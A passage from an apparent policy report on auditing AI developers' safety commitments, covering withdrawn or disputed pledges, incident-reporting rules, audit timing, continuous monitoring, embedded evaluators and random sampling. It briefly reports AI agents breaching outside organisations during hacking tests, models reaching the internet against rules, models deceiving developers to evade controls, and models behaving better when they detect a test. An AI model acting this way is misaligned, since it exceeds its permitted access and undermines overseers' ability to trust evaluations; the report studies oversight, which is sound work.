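A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some of the 16 companies also do little model development, so the promise about weights barely applied to them. A high score does not prove good conduct either, because the companies supplied all the evidence. Still, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, the public could confirm only about half of what they had promised, and the White House had created no way to check the rest.

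Later promises were more specific, which made some breaches easier to see. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases collected by the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies. The group is critical of the companies, and their replies below come from its account.

In August 2025, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. An auditor could have spotted this conflict in minutes by comparing the two numbers.

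In OpenAI's case, the dispute was about what its own framework required. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for hacking ability. The Midas Project argues that, under the framework, this rating meant OpenAI needed safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. An auditor could not have settled this by inspecting more records, because the two sides agreed on what OpenAI had done.

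Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update made a model much more capable. When it released an improved version of its Deep Think mode in February 2026, it first said that its evaluations of an older model applied. It later said that further tests had also confirmed the release was safe. A week afterwards it released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

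Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, but a new version in February 2026 dropped that promise. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

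Both reasons have merit. If one developer pauses while its rivals continue, it loses business and the world may be no safer. A strict rule also gives staff a motive to find that a model falls just below a threshold, which would lower the detection rate. But the same reasoning could excuse dropping almost any burdensome promise, and customers and governments may have relied on the original promise.

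An audit cannot find a breach of a promise the developer has already withdrawn. The state laws penalise a developer for not following its framework, but let it change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Larger fines might therefore lead developers to promise less, much as some participants leave a voluntary programme when penalties rise. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner framework to satisfy SB 53. A state could reduce this problem by requiring developers to announce any weaker rule some months before it applies, and by telling auditors to judge each decision by the framework in force when it was made.

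### What late detection is worth

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Some of Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during faulty tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

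Developers might not have to report incidents like these under the state laws, which define a critical safety incident mainly by deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if this happens outside a test of that behaviour and shows a greater risk of catastrophe. When an incident qualifies, New York and Illinois give the developer 72 hours to report it, and California gives 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These deadlines begin when the developer learns of the incident, so they give developers no reason to look for incidents sooner.

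A yearly audit would rarely detect a breach in time to stop its first effects. On average, a breach would happen six months before the next audit. If the audit took three months and the developer published the report a month later, the public would learn of the breach ten months after it happened. At the pace of one major new model every 110 days, two or three more models would have come out by then.

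A late audit can still be useful. If a developer discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a fine ten months away deters 92 percent as much as an immediate one. Correcting the developer's procedures can also prevent a repeat, even if the audited model has been retired, because the same staff and procedures will probably produce the next model.

But a late audit cannot undo harm that has already happened. Suppose a missing safeguard creates a one in 1,000 chance each month of an accident that costs $1 billion. On average, each month of delay then costs $1 million, and finding the fault after one month instead of ten saves $9 million. If someone steals a model's weights, no later penalty can get every copy back. Auditors should check the safeguards against such harm before the developer trains or releases the model.

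### Other ways of checking

No single method catches every kind of breach:

| Method | What it catches best | What it can miss | Cost | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks of records | Routine breaches | A single grave breach; anything missing from the list | Low for each check | The developer keeps the list |
| Yearly full audit | Weak procedures; gaps between the framework and practice | Short-lived breaches; careful concealment | Weeks or months of expert work | The developer chooses and pays the auditor |
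| Continuous monitoring | Events that software can recognise | Poor judgement; new kinds of breach | High to set up, low for each event | The developer runs the equipment |
| Embedded evaluators | Problems during training and before release | Work they are not shown | Full-time experts at each developer | Pay, friendships and other business |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment; single grave decisions | Faults that staff overlook or accept | Low for the authority, possibly high for the employee | Fear of losing a job |

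Continuous monitoring is much better than sampling when a computer can recognise the violation. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 hacking tests a month, and in ten of them the model reaches the open internet against the rules. An auditor who examines 60 tests at random each month has a 46 percent chance of finding at least one violation, and about an 85 percent chance over three months. Software that checks every outgoing connection could flag a violation the same day. The auditor would then confirm that the software is switched on, covers every test and reports to someone who will act.

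Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, might be able to judge whether managers had good reasons to release a model, which software cannot easily do. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators will have access similar to an employee's and can observe training and talk to staff. OpenAI has also committed to letting outside experts in.

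Such access could prevent harm that a yearly audit would find only afterwards, but it makes independence harder to protect. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to other firms. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and it is discussing trials with non-profit evaluators, who would use their own money.

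Non-profits have conflicts of interest too. METR, an evaluator that takes no payment from AI companies, disclosed that it shares a building with some of their staff and that its free access to their models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Few people have the necessary skills, so evaluators and developers often know each other. The US farm inspectors had a similar problem, since they lived among the farmers they checked and disliked reporting them.

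Outside evaluators also depend on developers for enough time to test a model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, reports in its published disclosure that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

An authority could reduce this dependence by choosing the auditor and setting the timetable. New York and Illinois already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. The states could add the auditors' fees to that charge and assign auditors at random, so that no auditor would need to please a developer to be hired again.

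Whistleblowers can reveal what a developer keeps out of its records. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also forbids developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed. An engineer on another team who notices a hidden training run would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has similar protections, while New York's Act has none, according to DLA Piper.

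Random audits can help whistleblowers by hiding the reason for a visit. If an authority audits only after a tip, the developer can infer from any audit that someone has talked. If the authority makes five random audits for each one that follows a tip, and the two kinds look the same from outside, a developer that assumes there was an informant has only a one in six chance of being right.

### The case for and against random checks

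The best reason to include random checks is that a developer cannot control or predict what auditors will examine. If it suggests which projects to examine, or if auditors always examine the most famous model, its staff can prepare those files and neglect the rest. They cannot do this when auditors draw at random from sealed records. Random sampling also lets an authority compare developers by the share of sampled decisions that broke the developer's own rules, which it could not do if each auditor chose cases by hunch.

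Random checks of ordinary work may also avoid a problem with safety tests. Evaluators told NPR that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Auditors could instead draw from records of work a model has already done for customers or staff, where there was no special test to detect. This works only if the developer keeps such records and can share them without exposing private information.

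But random checks would probably miss a single serious breach, and they are less necessary where auditors can examine every major release. The small state fines also weaken the case for random checks, because a higher chance of paying $1 million will not deter a violation worth $58 million.

An audit sample with no violations may also mean little if the rules are weak. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its SB 53 framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. She wants independent experts to write the standards, as they do in financial accounting. She quotes Dean Ball, who disagrees: he thinks the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to set the best standards and prefers to leave room for technical experts. Even if he is right, a random audit can establish only whether a developer kept its promises, so someone else must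 judge whether those promises were good enough.

Random checks are worth including in a yearly audit but are a poor substitute for one. They cost little once auditors are inside the company, and they make it harder for a developer to hide everyday carelessness among thousands of records. The first part of the budget should still go to complete checks of dangerous decisions. Under the present state laws, the threat of publication probably matters more than that of a fine.

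### How far the tax and farm evidence applies

The same arithmetic largely applies to AI developers, because the chance of drawing a bad record does not depend on whether it is a tax invoice or a release decision. Sampling a developer's log also won't reveal entries missing from it, just as the farm sample did not reveal a missing state. An attorney general who rarely sues would weaken the Illinois audits, much as lenient committees weakened the farm checks.

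The findings on fear do not apply well to frontier AI developers. The small Uruguayan firms reacted to audit letters regardless of the stated odds, but a company with lawyers can read the penalty clause and estimate the chance that the state will use it. The wealthy Minnesotans who reported less income when threatened with an audit are a closer comparison, though that result was uncertain.

The Danish finding that audits mainly improve the conduct of people who made honest mistakes may apply better to AI developers. They are following new and unclearly worded laws and frameworks, so early audits may well find misunderstandings that developers are willing to fix. Correcting misunderstandings would not help with a developer that knowingly broke a rule to beat a rival to market.

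A closely watched developer may be honest mainly about what outsiders can see, just as Danish taxpayers rarely evaded tax on income that others had reported. Customers can test a public model, and journalists can compare its published scores with the developer's promises, as the xAI case shows. But outsiders cannot see who has access to the weights, how staff use unreleased models or why managers waived a test. The low scores for weight security in the White House study fit this pattern, though they measure disclosure more than conduct. Auditors should therefore spend most of their time on what only the developer can see.

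The nearest tax precedent is HMRC's close supervision of the largest businesses. It shows that an authority can keep a limited number of complex firms under regular review, but it doesn't show how much the review deters them.

An experiment on developers could not answer that quickly either. Six developers are too few to compare as companies, so an authority would have to vary the audit rate between teams or types of decision. If auditors recognised 80 percent of breaches, it would need about 5,200 checks in total to detect a fall in the breach rate from 10 to 7.5 percent. At 60 checks per developer each year, that would take more than 14 years. By then the companies, their models and the rules would probably have changed too much for early and late results to be comparable.
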